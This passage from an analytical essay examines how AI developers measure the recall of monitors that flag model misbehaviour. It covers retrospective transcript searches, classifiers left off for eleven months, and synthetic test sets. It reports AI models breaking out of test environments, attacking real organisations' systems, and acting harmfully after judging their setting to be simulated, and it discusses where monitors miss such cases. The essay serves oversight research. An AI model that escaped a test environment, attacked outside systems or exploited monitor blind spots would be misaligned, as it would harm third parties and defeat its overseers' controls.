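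### Searching the archives

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how a thorough review can miss a case. It describes a review of 141,006 runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment. The review began on 23 July, and staff identified three incidents the next day, one dating from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

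Commentators and politicians asked what other incidents might be undiscovered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because these incidents surfaced only after another company's troubles prompted a later review. A letter to Anthropic from Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

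The 141,006 runs did not include every relevant transcript. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant ones because there were so many transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation, and found a fourth incident, from January. No audit of the original runs could have found it, however large the sample, because its transcript wasn't among them. The rule of three applies only to the collection that auditors sample from.

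The wider scan was a response to this problem. Its first stage narrowed about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is evidence that it works, but finding four out of four is compatible with a recall of about 51%. Anthropic also designed the scan after studying those incidents, so it is probably better at finding similar ones than at finding anything new. A random audit of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would help very little, because even if reviewers read 10,000 of them and found nothing bad, the rule of three would still allow about 140,000 bad transcripts among the 472 million.

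Another of Anthropic's retrospective searches has a similar limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. A model later searched the transcripts Anthropic had kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and none of them showed worrying misuse. This result is evidence about the search's precision, but it can't be used to estimate how many cases the search missed.

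### Synthetic cases as a substitute

Developers make up for the shortage of real cases with synthetic ones, which they can produce by the thousand. Felicia and colleagues say StepShield's runs are synthetic because real events are too rare for statistics and companies can't release their logs. If a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 synthetic attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on attacks of that kind is 93.5% to 96.2%. This narrow interval doesn't account for differences between synthetic and real attacks.

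Measured recall can differ widely between synthetic collections. In Anthropic's tests, one monitor flagged 96% of the conversations in a collection that the testers had selected for stealth, but only 72% of the single outputs in another. Part of the gap depends on what counts as misbehaviour, since some of the missed outputs contained actions that the monitored model considered and then rejected.

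A second monitor flagged every synthetic transcript that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of the seven real transcripts in the table. If its recall on real cases were 98%, it would miss two or more out of seven less than 1% of the time, so the real cases were probably harder for it. They also involved recklessness and security risks rather than scheming. An earlier version of this monitor had caught 92% of the synthetic cases and six of the seven real ones. A difference of one transcript is too small to show that the monitor got worse on real cases, but its improvement on synthetic cases is not evidence that it got better on real ones.

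Testers can make synthetic cases more realistic by starting from an actual incident. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. A hundred runs would give testers about 80 bad transcripts. But all 80 would come from one incident, so testers would learn how reliably the monitor catches that scenario and very little about how well it catches others.

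The simulation also changes whether a monitor should flag a transcript. Newer models took harmful actions in it only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A monitor that passed the transcript on that basis would be right about the test, but the real incident was missed because of the same leniency. Testers therefore have to decide in advance whether such a run counts as misbehaviour, and instruct the monitor accordingly.

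Synthetic tests also contain only the kinds of misconduct somebody thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the kinds of misbehaviour in its test set and 20% of all other kinds. If those other kinds make up 30% of real cases, the monitor's recall in deployment is about 73%, and adding more synthetic cases of the same kinds would not reveal this.

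I think synthetic cases are most useful for finding faults. A monitor that misses obvious synthetic theft will probably miss obvious real theft, and a planted transcript that never reaches a reviewer shows that a filter is broken, even if the transcript looks unnatural. High recall on synthetic cases is weaker evidence that the monitor will catch real ones, particularly if engineers used similar cases to tune it.

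A developer should therefore report results on real cases separately, as counts, however few there are. It can keep a permanent test set of every incident found by an employee, an outside victim or a later search, provided that nobody uses the set for tuning. The set will grow slowly. If a monitor caught 16 of the first 20 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 58% to 92%, and this estimate would apply only to the kind of incident that people discover without the monitor.
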